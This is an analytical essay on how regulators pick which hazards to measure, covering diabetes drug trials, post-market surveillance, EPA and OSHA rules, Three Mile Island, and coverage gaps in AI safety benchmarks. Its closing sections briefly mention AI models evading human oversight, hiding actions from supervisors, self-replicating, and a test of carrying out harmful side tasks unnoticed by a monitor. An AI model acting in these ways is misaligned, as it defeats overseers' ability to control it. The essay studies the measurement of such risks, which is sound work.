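In trials of the diabetes drug troglitazone, two of about 2,500 patients had both liver injury and jaundice, which would predict roughly one death or liver transplant per 12,500 patients. These two cases were a warning, even though a trial of that size was unlikely to include a death. The FDA approved the drug in 1997, and it left the American market in 2000 after dozens of reports of liver failure.

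Both proxies have another advantage over the one in CAST because regulators use them to raise suspicion. A false alarm can deprive patients of a useful drug. In CAST, doctors had taken an improved proxy as proof of benefit, so they kept prescribing a drug that killed people.

### Making companies count heart attacks

Rosiglitazone, a chemical relative of troglitazone, led the FDA to try measuring the severe harm itself, which was more expensive. Companies had won approval for diabetes drugs by showing that the drugs lowered HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months. Good control of blood sugar reduces damage to the eyes and kidneys. But heart disease is the leading cause of death in people with diabetes, and there were reasons to doubt that lowering blood sugar always helped prevent it.

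FDA (2018), a briefing for the agency's advisers, lists several signs of harm from diabetes treatments. In the ACCORD trial, 257 patients died under intensive treatment to lower blood sugar, against 203 under standard treatment. Pooled trials of muraglitazar, a drug then awaiting approval, showed more than twice the rate of deaths, heart attacks and strokes. In 2007 a combined analysis of 42 rosiglitazone trials suggested 43 per cent more heart attacks. In 2008 the FDA's advisers voted 14–2 in favour of long-term evidence on heart safety for all new diabetes drugs.

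FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) kept HbA1c as proof that a drug worked but added two limits on cardiovascular risk. Before approval, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8, which meant the data had to rule out an increase of 80 per cent or more. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to bring it below 1.3. Under the guidance, an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8.

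These limits determined how many severe events a company had to observe. For a trial with two equal groups and d events in total,

upper limit ≈ estimated ratio × e^(3.92/√d).

The table applies this to the event counts FDA reports for three drugs, assuming each drug had no effect on the risk.

| Drug | Events in the original application | Upper limit | Events in the later outcome trial | Upper limit |
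|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1.86 | 1,222 | 1.12 |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1.89 | 1,302 | 1.11 |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 2.52 | 621 | 1.17 |

Before the guidance, a company could submit data that did not rule out a near-doubling of the risk. If a drug does not raise the risk, a trial needs about 122 events for a 90 per cent chance of ruling out a 1.8-fold risk, and about 611 for a 1.3-fold risk. Semaglutide's pre-approval trial was designed around 122 events. Companies reached these numbers faster by recruiting older and sicker patients. Earlier trials had often excluded these patients, who were more like the people who would take the drugs.

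By 2018 eight drugs had completed outcome trials, and none had shown an increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined. Some reduced the risk, so the FDA also approved empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing it (RAPS, *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*). The trials also revealed harms other than those that had prompted the guidance. *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies* (Granger and Sharma, 2020) reports a 27 per cent increase in heart failure with saxagliptin and nearly twice as many amputations with canagliflozin. Empagliflozin, a similar drug, showed no such increase in amputations, so the canagliflozin result may partly reflect chance or differences between the trials.

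These trials were expensive. An industry expert quoted by Pink Sheet (2008) expected companies to need 4,000 to 6,000 patients at about $30,000 each, or $120 million to $180 million per drug, not counting the extra cost of long follow-up. The saxagliptin trial enrolled 16,492 patients. By the time *New Antihyperglycemic Drugs and Heart Failure* was published, companies had enrolled more than 160,000 people in such trials. At $30,000 each, that would come to nearly $5 billion, although large trials may well cost less per patient.

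The trials were supposed to catch dangerous drugs, and they caught none. The concern about rosiglitazone may have been mistaken, since the FDA restricted its use in 2010 but lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after experts re-examined a large trial. Ordinary trials could also sometimes reveal a doubling of risk, as they did with muraglitazar. But the required trials may still have been worth the money. Companies may have dropped risky drugs because they knew they would have to run the trials, and the trials unexpectedly showed that some diabetes drugs protect the heart.

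AJMC's *Narrow vote calls for keeping drug safety trials but many see changes* reports that the FDA's advisers were also divided, voting 10–9 in October 2018 to keep the requirement to rule out excess cardiovascular risk for all new diabetes drugs, even those with no warning sign. The FDA nevertheless withdrew the 2008 guidance and both limits in March 2020, explaining that no trial had found an increased risk of heart attacks and similar events.

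The replacement, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), recommends at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug, with 1,500 patients taking it for a year and 500 for two. It also sets minimum numbers of older patients and of people with heart or kidney disease. This is much stricter than ICH E1, which calls for only 100 patients to take a drug for a year. But the 2020 document sets a minimum for exposure rather than for heart attacks. If 1 per cent of patients had an event each year and the comparison group was the same size, the trials would produce about 80 events, enough to bring the upper confidence limit on the risk ratio for a harmless drug down to 1.55. The document was still a draft in 2026.

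Trials could therefore measure a severe harm directly with enough money, if the harm was common enough among the patients. This approach would work poorly for liver failure, because at one case per 10,000 patients a year, collecting 611 cases would take about six million patient-years.

### Watching drugs after approval

A drug gets that much exposure only once it is on sale. The FDA has long collected reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies. These reports are useful for detecting unusual injuries that rarely have other causes, but a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to report the painkiller. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm. AI incident counts have the same problem.

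After rofecoxib, Congress required the FDA in 2007 to build a system covering the records of at least 100 million people by 2012. The system, Sentinel, went into full operation in 2016. Insurers and health systems keep their own data, run the FDA's queries on it, and send back summary results, so the agency can see how many people took a drug as well as how many became ill. Two million people taking a drug like rofecoxib would accumulate 8,700 patient-years in under two days.

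Even a comparison of many patients can be unfair, because doctors choose who gets which drug. Dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010, soon attracted a flood of reports of serious bleeding. A pilot version of Sentinel found that new users bled less often than people starting warfarin, the older drug, which suggested that doctors were more inclined to report problems with a new product. A later FDA study of Medicare patients, which adjusted much more carefully for differences between the two groups, found fewer brain bleeds with dabigatran but 28 per cent more bleeding in the stomach and gut, an increase the pilot had not shown.

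Claims data also work best for injuries that have a clear diagnosis code and send patients to hospital soon after they start a drug. A small rise in a common disease after ten years would be much harder to attribute to the drug. Sentinel makes rare harms easier to count, but only after patients have suffered them.

### Acting on what surveillance finds

The 2007 law also let the FDA order new safety warnings and require companies to study a suspected risk after approval. The agency can require a study only if it decides that side-effect reports and systems like Sentinel won't be enough. These powers address the delay in updating rofecoxib's label more directly than better statistics would have.

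Removing a drug is slower because, although the FDA has had the power to withdraw approval since 1962, a company can contest the decision. In practice, dangerous drugs usually leave the market because the manufacturer agrees to withdraw them, as Merck did. The delay matters most for drugs approved on a surrogate endpoint, because such approvals rely on the FDA being able to reverse its decision if a later trial has disappointing results.

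Under that arrangement, the FDA approved Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, in 2011 because it appeared to reduce births before 37 weeks, which stood in for better health in the babies. In 2019 a larger trial found no effect on early births or the babies' health. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the company objected, and the final decision to withdraw it came in April 2023. In 2021 the agency also approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it cleared deposits from the brain, despite conflicting evidence that it slowed the disease. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, argues that the problem goes beyond any one drug and that reform has to change the FDA's priorities.

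In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval, and gave it a faster process for withdrawing the drug if the trial fails.

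## What besides measurability decides which hazards are regulated?

Congress strengthened drug law in 1938 and 1962 because of deaths and birth defects, not because better tests had become available. Rival explanations to measurability therefore include disasters, as well as public fear, the powers that laws and courts give a regulator, the interests of the people who write the rules, and honest disagreement about which harms are worst. American rules on pollution, workplace chemicals and nuclear power provide evidence on most of these.

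### What the rival explanations predict

The Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gave a version of the disaster explanation in *Reducing Risk* (1990). The board wrote that Congress had usually passed new environmental laws once damage was obvious, such as smog over cities or a decline in bald eagles. If that's right, slow, scattered harms would be regulated later than conspicuous ones, even when both are equally easy to measure.

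Morgenstern (1987), the EPA's director of policy analysis, described several other pressures in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. One came from homeowners near a waste dump, who still wanted it cleaned up after hearing that other dumps had scored higher on a hazard scale. If public fear like this decides what an agency does, its priorities should match opinion polls better than its own experts' estimates.

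Regulators also have to do what the law requires. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the EPA's dozen or so statutes left it little flexibility to set priorities by risk. Morgenstern added that nobody accepted "we were working on something more important" as an excuse for a missed deadline. If this explanation is right, an agency will neglect even a large, well-measured hazard that no statute covers.

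People who suspect that vested interests influence standards expect cheap rules to be adopted before expensive ones. The Chemical Safety Board suspected such influence on the industry-heavy committee that wrote the refinery indicators, and critics have raised the same concern about the European committees on AI. Politicians can also redirect an agency, as they have with NIST. Agencies have interests of their own. Morgenstern observed that an established programme has staff and outside supporters who defend it. It also accumulates data that justify spending more on it, while a new programme struggles because it has little data. A hazard may therefore be well measured partly because it was already a priority.

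The last explanation is that people disagree about which harms matter most. Morgenstern asked whether Americans cared more about a low risk of birth defects in future generations or about more stomach illness now. People could disagree about this even with perfect data on both risks. If such disagreements are important, the ranking of hazards should change a lot depending on which type of harm is considered.

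### How the EPA ranked its own problems

For the 1987 report *Unfinished Business*, about 75 EPA managers and experts spent about nine months comparing 31 environmental problems. Separate groups ranked the problems by cancer risk, other health risks, ecological damage and "welfare" effects, such as damage to buildings. They considered the risk that remained under existing controls and ignored the cost of reducing it, whether people had chosen to run it, and whether the EPA had any legal power over it.

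The groups had to rely on judgement more than they had expected. For example, they had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but hundreds or even thousands of other chemicals might have belonged in that category. The 30 could have been the worst of them or a small part of the problem.

Morgenstern compared the rankings with the EPA's level of effort and with national opinion polls, whose categories don't exactly match the EPA's. The table shows some of the results.

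| Problem | Experts' view of the risk | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | Relatively high | Low | High |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

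The EPA's effort followed public concern more closely than it followed the experts' estimates, as the public-fear explanation predicts. The exception is accidental releases, which both the public and the experts took seriously but the EPA did little about. Like refinery explosions, these releases are rare and potentially severe, so the difficulty of measuring them may partly explain why the EPA did little, but Morgenstern gives no reason.

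Indoor radon is good evidence against measurability as the main explanation. This radioactive gas seeps into houses from the ground, and a cheap detector can measure it. The EPA also had better information on cancer, the harm radon causes, than on any other harm. Radon was still neglected, because the agency had no clear legal authority over indoor air and the public wasn't very worried about it. These two causes are hard to separate, because Congress tends to write laws about what voters fear.

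Ecological damage fits the measurability claim better. The EPA had no generally accepted method for assessing it, and the experts who ranked it thought the agency had paid it too little attention. Morgenstern reports that some observers attributed this to the EPA's growing ability to quantify health effects. But the experts who ranked welfare effects also thought the agency had paid those too little attention, even though standard methods for assessing them already existed.

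No problem ranked high in all four types of risk, and global warming ranked near the top or the bottom depending on which type people considered, so the disagreement over values was real. Public opinion may have reflected different values as well as ignorance. Konisky (2001), in *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, explains that experts mostly rank health risks by expected deaths and illness, while the public also considers whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe, whether people can control it and how well scientists understand it. Someone who fears a chemical plant explosion more than radon may be giving extra weight to the worst outcomes.

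Some risks, such as water pollution from factories, may have ranked low because the EPA had already spent so much on controlling them, so a low ranking didn't always mean wasted effort. Morgenstern thought this didn't apply to waste sites, where the risk looked low even though the agency hadn't worked on them for long. He hadn't compared the costs of reducing each risk, but he suspected that the first spending on a neglected problem would do more good than extra spending on a favoured one.

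The Science Advisory Board endorsed the approach in 1990 and urged the EPA to use whatever discretion it had over its budget to address the most serious risks. Konisky reports that *Unfinished Business* did not immediately change public opinion or how the agency spent its money. But it led to similar ranking projects in all ten of the EPA's regional offices and more than thirty states and municipalities. When Konisky combined 39 rankings of health risks, indoor air pollution came first, while hazardous waste came ninth or tenth of the 13 categories he listed. This agreement supports the original ranking only modestly, because most projects used a list of problems much like the EPA's. The report also helped people argue for a cost-benefit test for every environmental rule, so its main influence may have been on arguments about regulation rather than on budgets.

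### When a court demands a measurement

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, as *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits* reports. Benzene is an industrial solvent that causes leukaemia. OSHA had strong evidence of cancer at high exposures but much less at 10 parts per million or below. Its policy was to assume that no amount of a cancer-causing chemical was safe and to set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet.

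The American Petroleum Institute sued, and a federal appeals court threw out OSHA's new benzene limit. On 2 July 1980 the Supreme Court upheld that result in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case, though no opinion had majority support. Washington Legal Foundation (2020), a business-friendly legal group, summarises the leading opinion as requiring OSHA to find that "a significant risk of material health impairment exists" before it sets a standard for a toxic substance. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the law required no such finding.

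Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the leading opinion, said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was plainly not significant, but that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. He added that OSHA didn't need anything close to scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions.

A risk of one in a thousand would have been very hard to observe directly. Suppose 7 in 1,000 people normally develop leukaemia during their lives, and a low exposure to benzene raises that to 8. A study would need about 156,000 exposed workers, and as many unexposed people, to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Regulators therefore usually extrapolate from higher exposures. If 50 parts per million caused 50 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, a straight line down to zero would predict one extra death per 1,000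 at 1 part per million. The true number could be lower if the body copes well with small doses, or higher if the effect levels off at large ones. OSHA therefore had to produce a number to meet the court's test, but could base it largely on an assumption.

The test delayed the benzene limit without changing it. In 1986, unions were still asking a federal court to make OSHA act, and the judges in *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC* called it "undisputed" that benzene posed significant health risks. OSHA set the limit at 1 part per million again in 1987, nine years after its first attempt, this time with an estimate of the risk.

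The effect on other chemicals was larger. In 1989 OSHA tried to set or tighten limits for 428 substances at once, and an appeals court struck them all down in 1992, largely because the agency had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk. OSHA could still act where the data were good. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld its limit on cotton dust, which damages textile workers' lungs, and ruled that the agency did not also have to weigh costs against benefits.

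The data were much weaker for cottonseed mills, which produce a similar dust. According to a Justice Department brief, the government found too little evidence of a significant risk there to justify a lower limit. But every medical expert recommended regular health checks for the workers, partly to collect the missing evidence, and OSHA required them. This is a sensible compromise for a hazard that nobody can yet quantify, because the checks protect some workers in the meantime and can eventually show whether a limit is necessary.

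In the Benzene case, compliance with the limit was easier to measure than its benefit. An inspector can easily check whether a factory's air contains more than 1 part per million of benzene, so the limit would have passed ISO and IEC's verifiability rule, but OSHA had trouble showing how many people it would save. A legal test that requires an agency to show such a benefit can block a rule against a severe hazard even when compliance is simple to check.

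### Regulating air pollution without measuring risk first

The EPA faced a similar obstacle with hazardous air pollutants, which can cause cancer, birth defects and other serious harm. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the agency to identify those that posed unacceptable health risks and then limit them, but in twenty years the agency set standards for only seven.

In 1990 Congress itself chose which air pollutants the EPA had to regulate. The law listed 190, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics*, but one was included by clerical error and removed in 1991, leaving 189. For each industry that emitted them in large amounts, the EPA had to look at what the best plants already achieved. Existing plants then had to do at least as well as the average of the cleanest 12 per cent, or of the cleanest five in an industry with fewer than 30 plants. New plants had to match the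 best similar plant.

Suppose 100 plants of equal size make the same chemical. The cleanest 12 each release 2 kilograms of a pollutant per tonne of product, and the other 88 release 10. If those 88 all cut their emissions to 2, the average falls from about 9 to 2, a drop of 78 per cent. The regulator needs to know how much each plant emits and how the cleanest plants control their emissions, but doesn't need to know how many cancers the pollutant causes.

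The EPA had to examine the remaining health risk eight years after each standard and tighten the limits if necessary. Congress also set deadlines, and if the EPA missed one by 18 months, the states had to write the limits themselves.

This worked much faster than the old approach, but slower than Congress wanted. GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2006) reports that the EPA finished 96 rules for large industrial sources by 2004, four years late. Estimated emissions of all air toxics fell by about 35 per cent between 1993 and 2002. EPA's *Second Integrated Urban Air Toxics Report to Congress* credits its rules with removing an estimated 1.5 million tons a year from industrial and other stationary sources, and reports a 66 per cent reduction in benzene. Air monitoring results in EPA's *Ambient Concentrations of Selected Air Toxics* support the general trend, with average levels of eight important pollutants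 falling by 4 to 52 per cent, mostly over the years 2003 to 2020.

It is uncertain how much of the fall in emissions was due to the best-plant rules. GAO warned that part of the apparent fall might not be real, because the EPA had changed how it estimated emissions, and that some states had set stricter limits of their own. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements in Air Toxics Emissions Data Needed to Conduct Residual Risk Assessments* (2007) also found the data's reliability uncertain, but judged it reasonable to conclude that emissions had fallen and that the rules had contributed.

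A fall in tons emitted doesn't show how much harm the rules prevented, because a small amount of one chemical can be more dangerous than a large amount of another. An industry whose best plants are dirty gets a lenient limit, however toxic its emissions are. According to GAO's *Air Pollution*, EPA scientists expected 25 to 40 per cent of sources to pose significant risks of serious disease even after meeting the new standards. Later health reviews were meant to address these remaining risks, but they brought back the measurement problem that Congress had tried to avoid. The Science Advisory Board questioned the EPA's review method and the available data, and the reviews fell years behind schedule.

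Measurability also affected the programme's budget. The EPA could estimate how many illnesses it prevented by reducing smog and soot, and over 90 per cent of the benefits it counted in a 1999 study of clean-air rules came from reducing these and a few other common pollutants. It had no such estimate for air toxics, because that would have required data on how small changes in exposure to each of 187 pollutants affect health. Officials and others told GAO that the lack of proven benefits reinforced the programme's low priority. Its share of clean-air funding fell from 19 per cent in 2003 to 12 per cent in 2005, when the EPA had yet to write most of its rules for small sources. But the agency also believed that smog and similar pollution did more harm, which may have justified giving air toxics a lower priority.

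Avoiding risk estimates allowed the EPA to write rules for a large group of hazards it had neglected for twenty years. The work was easier because Congress had already decided which pollutants mattered and because there were cleaner plants to copy. The cleanest 12 per cent of plants would be a poor standard for a hazard that no company has yet learned to control.

### Three Mile Island and the largest pipe break

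Before 1979, American nuclear regulators focused on severe equipment failures over lesser ones, almost the opposite of what the claim about measurable minor hazards predicts. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), regulators and the industry had asked what the worst possible equipment failure was. One answer was a break in a huge pipe carrying the water that cools the reactor. Engineers studied this accident thoroughly and designed plants to survive it. They came to believe that if a plant could handle a large break, nobody needed to worry about lesser failures.

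On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened as intended and then stuck. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, so the operators thought it was shut, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators feared that the cooling system was filling completely and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core went without water for long periods and was severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would have been safe, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

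Automatic equipment has to control a large break because it happens too fast for people to respond, whereas a small leak gives operators time to intervene and make mistakes. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. The operators could not silence the unimportant ones, and their training had not prepared them for this.

Regulators already had data on small breaks. A government-sponsored study estimated in 1974 that they were much more likely than the large breaks that governed plant design, and could have the same consequences. Since American plants had already run for more than 400 reactor-years, the President's Commission thought such an accident should have been expected. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps. Thirteen months before the Pennsylvania accident, an engineer at the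 company that supplied both reactors urged it to send out clear instructions, but it didn't. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, stressed in his *Supplemental View* that specialists had already analysed and predicted this type of accident.

Regulators don't always put measurable minor hazards first. They gave their closest attention to a severe accident that had never happened at a commercial plant, and neglected a likelier one, the small break, whose probability they could estimate. That accident wasn't a minor hazard, though, because the size of the leak was a poor guide to how much harm could follow.

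Ease of analysis may still have influenced the choice. The large break was simple to specify, and engineers could calculate whether the core would stay cool after it. They had no comparable way to calculate whether a tired operator would misread a light. The commission blamed a widespread "mindset" in which people concentrated on equipment and assumed operators could only improve matters. That mindset and the lack of a good test for human error probably reinforced each other.

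Planning for the worst pipe break still proved useful at Three Mile Island. Only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped from the plant in the first month, while 7.5 million stayed in the reactor's cooling system and millions more in the buildings around it. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, an industry fact sheet, states that the accident caused no injuries or deaths. But when analyzing the containment building, the plant's owner and the regulator had agreed that hydrogen would not build up significantly for weeks after a large break. In the accident, enough of it collected within ten hours to burn or explode inside the building.

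## Which AI risks do benchmarks and governance documents cover?

Like the nuclear engineers who studied the largest pipe break, people who test AI models need a hazard they can specify, because a test needs particular questions and a rule for scoring the answers. Most public tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions and scoring rules that researchers use to compare models. Several groups have tallied the risks that benchmarks cover, and another has done the same for laws and policies on AI.

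### From a list of hazards to a score

AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, shows how a hazard becomes a test. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, released the first full version in December 2024. Its working groups started with a list of 12 hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide, indiscriminate weapons, defamation and bad medical or financial advice. For each hazard, they set rules for what a chatbot's answer must not contain. Writers produced about 24,000 prompts that might draw out that content, and MLCommons keeps half of them secret so that developers can't train their models on them. Other AI models check the answers, and the chatbot's grade, from "poor" to "excellent", depends on the share that violate the rules.

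A severe hazard can go through these steps as easily as a mild one. The weapons prompts measure whether the chatbot gives out forbidden information, much as the button-battery standard measures whether a child can open the compartment. They don't measure deaths, or even whether the instructions would work. But a test like this can cover only hazards that show up in a chatbot's answer. No single answer can show that a model would hide its actions from its supervisors during a week of work, or that a few companies are gaining too much power.

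Pooling test results can also hide how severe the failures are. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards and gives the top grade to any model that answers no more than 0.1 per cent of the 12,000 prompts badly. That allows 12 bad answers, so a model that defames 12 people and a model that gives 12 usable recipes for nerve gas would both get the top grade. The overall grade alone would not expose the second model, but AILuminate also grades each hazard separately, and 12 failures in 1,000 prompts would show up there as 1.2 per cent.

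COMPL-AI, which ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released in October 2024, breaks the EU AI Act into technical requirements and matches them to existing benchmarks. Companies can run these benchmarks, but the method can only score requirements that already have a test.

### What 195,000 benchmark questions test

The EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models lists 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that could contribute to large-scale harm. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of this list existing benchmarks cover. It uses six benchmarks with a total of 194,955 questions. The largest, MMLU, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the second largest, BBQ, tests for social stereotypes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tests. The table shows the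 main results.

| What the questions test | Questions | Average share of each benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Manipulating or deceiving people | 642 | 0.9% |
| Attacking computer systems | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 | 0.004% |
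| Acting autonomously | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 | 0% |
| Doing AI research | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one question can have several labels.

An earlier version of the paper gave 53.7 per cent for hallucination and 28.9 per cent for bias. These were shares of all the questions pooled together, and they can still be calculated from the counts in the table. The later version works out the shares within each benchmark and then averages them, so that MMLU, with 59 per cent of the questions, doesn't dominate the result. Bias drops from second place to third because 96 per cent of the bias questions come from BBQ, which now has the same weight as each of the other five benchmarks.

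The hallucination figure is poor evidence that anyone put hallucination ahead of weapons. More than four-fifths of those questions come from MMLU, a test designed to measure knowledge, where a wrong answer to an exam question counts as a hallucination. TruthfulQA, which people wrote specifically to draw out falsehoods, supplies only 738.

The counts have other problems. MMLU's test has about 14,000 questions, not the 115,700 that Prandi and colleagues give. The larger number matches the total when about 100,000 practice questions are included, but developers don't report scores on those. Gemini also labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems, as tests of whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully. That looks like a mistake, and those questions account for nearly all the apparent coverage of that tendency.

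Prandi and colleagues checked Gemini's labels against those of human experts on 597 questions and found good agreement. But if only 17 of nearly 195,000 questions concern weapons, a sample of 597 would probably contain none of them, so the check provides very little evidence of how well the model recognises the rarest and most severe categories. Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps are too large for labelling errors to explain, which is probably right for these six benchmarks.

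The zeros depend much more on the choice of benchmarks. The paper's own survey of developers' reports lists SecureBio, a biosecurity test that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and SWE-bench, in which models fix faults in real software, but neither is among the six. By the time the paper came out in August 2025, each of the three capabilities with a zero had at least one public test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had published RE-Bench, which covers AI research tasks, and the UK's AI Security Institute had published RepliBench, which covers self-replication. SHADE-Arena tested whether a model could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing.

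Prandi and colleagues reply that they chose benchmarks that developers commonly cite in public, and that confidential testing doesn't help outsiders judge compliance. That's a fair point about accountability, but it concerns what companies disclose, not what anyone can measure. Secrecy can also be justified, because a precise question about making a virus more dangerous may teach the reader something. For this reason WMDP, a public benchmark from 2024 on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, had sensitive material removed before its release. Developers also run dangerous-capability tests that they don't publish in full. A count of public questions will therefore understate how much attention severe hazards get.

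The evidence supports only the narrower finding that some of the most widely cited benchmarks contain almost nothing about the worst risks. Seventeen questions are too few to be reassuring, because by the rule of three, a model that got all of them wrong could still answer about one in six similar questions correctly.

The paper may overstate how well benchmarks cover harmful manipulation. It groups its results under the four systemic risks in the EU code and reports 88.2 per cent coverage for harmful manipulation, 1.7 per cent for weapons, 0.8 per cent for cyberattacks and 0.4 per cent for loss of control. But the manipulation figure includes every question on hallucination or bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3 per cent of the total, test manipulation directly, so these benchmarks barely test any of the four risks.

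### How safety benchmarks treat severity

Most of those questions come from benchmarks not designed for safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks that do aim to prevent or reduce harm, found by searching machine-learning, language and fairness conferences and preprints. It records which risks each benchmark tests and how it scores them.

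Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81 per cent) test only risks that their makers had defined beforehand. Another 33 search for new forms of known risks, for example by generating new ways to trick a model into breaking its rules. Five cover problems that other fields have documented but safety testing has neglected, and two can reveal unexpected behaviour. Testing only predefined risks is a limitation, but it reveals little about how severe those risks are. The 170 would include a fixed list of prompts about nerve gas as well as a fixed list of insults.

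The scoring is more relevant to the claim about minor hazards, because a typical safety benchmark has no way to record that one failure is worse than another. In 166 benchmarks, or 79 per cent, the main or only result is a pass rate or failure rate. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on the researchers' own judgement or a language model's, or give no reason.

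These percentages are approximate, and Yu and colleagues describe the exact counts as indicative. They stopped adding benchmarks once new ones revealed no new patterns, which is a sensible way to find the kinds of problem that exist but doesn't produce a random sample. Their definition of safety also includes fairness and privacy, which increases the number of benchmarks on those subjects.

A benchmark can have several score levels and still ignore severity. AIR 2024 is in some ways careful in its coverage, drawing its hazards from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. An AI judge scores each response 1 for refusing a harmful request, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 0 for complying. The 0.5 reflects how clearly the model refused, regardless of how much harm the answer might do.

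Yu and colleagues want testers to estimate expected harm instead, by multiplying the failure rate by severity and by how often people make such requests. The frequency of requests changes the picture a great deal. On AIR 2024, Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 80.6 per cent of prompts for sexual content and 97.8 per cent of those about self-harm. In WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot exchanges, 5.93 per cent concerned sexual content and 0.05 per cent self-harm. The estimated failures per exchange are then

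- sexual content: 0.194 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0115
- self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.000011.

Failures on sexual content come out about a thousand times more common than failures on self-harm, so correcting for frequency alone would make self-harm seem hardly to matter. Self-harm failures do more harm in total only if a typical one is more than a thousand times as bad. That is plausible when the outcome may be a death, but no benchmark can settle it. (The paper's main table swaps the results for sexual content and violence, but its appendix lists them correctly.)

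Yu and colleagues worked through a full example for copyright, where court awards put a dollar value on the harm. They estimated that a chatbot service with a thousand daily users might face about $10,000 a year in liability, based on a typical award of $31,591. But awards vary enormously. If they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as the paper's cut-off points suggest, the average award would be about 13 times the typical one, because a few are so large. A calculation designed to include severity can therefore still leave out most of the harm if it uses a typical case.

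They also built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. To estimate potential harm, it weights the four levels of a clinical severity scale at 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, and accounts for the estimated number of teenagers using each chatbot. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the "good" standard 12.5 per cent of the time. But the estimated potential harm was about 14 times greater for OpenAI's model, largely because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. This ratio is only a rough guide because another model marked the answers, and it matched an expert on 77 per cent of 30 sampled items.

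This benchmark shows that testers can take a severe harm seriously without waiting for deaths. However, it used health surveys to estimate how common each problem is, and the method would be hard to extend to models escaping supervision because nobody has a comparable survey of how often they try. Missing frequency data still doesn't explain why 174 of the 210 benchmarks don't distinguish between degrees of harm. Doctors grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, and security engineers score software flaws by severity. AI researchers could agree on a rough scale too, although they would have to argue about values.

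### What laws and policies cover

Governance documents can include a hazard without a test for it, so they are probably less biased towards what people can measure. The MIT AI Risk Initiative and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University have mapped more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and similar documents. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate how well each document covered 24 listed risks. They chose it after a pilot that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents.

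In a March 2026 snapshot, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that governance documents most often covered security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. They least often covered AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, the devaluing of human work and culture, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm. Neither group includes dangerous capabilities or AI systems that pursue their own goals (the category closest to loss of control), so each of these two risks ranks somewhere between sixth and nineteenth.

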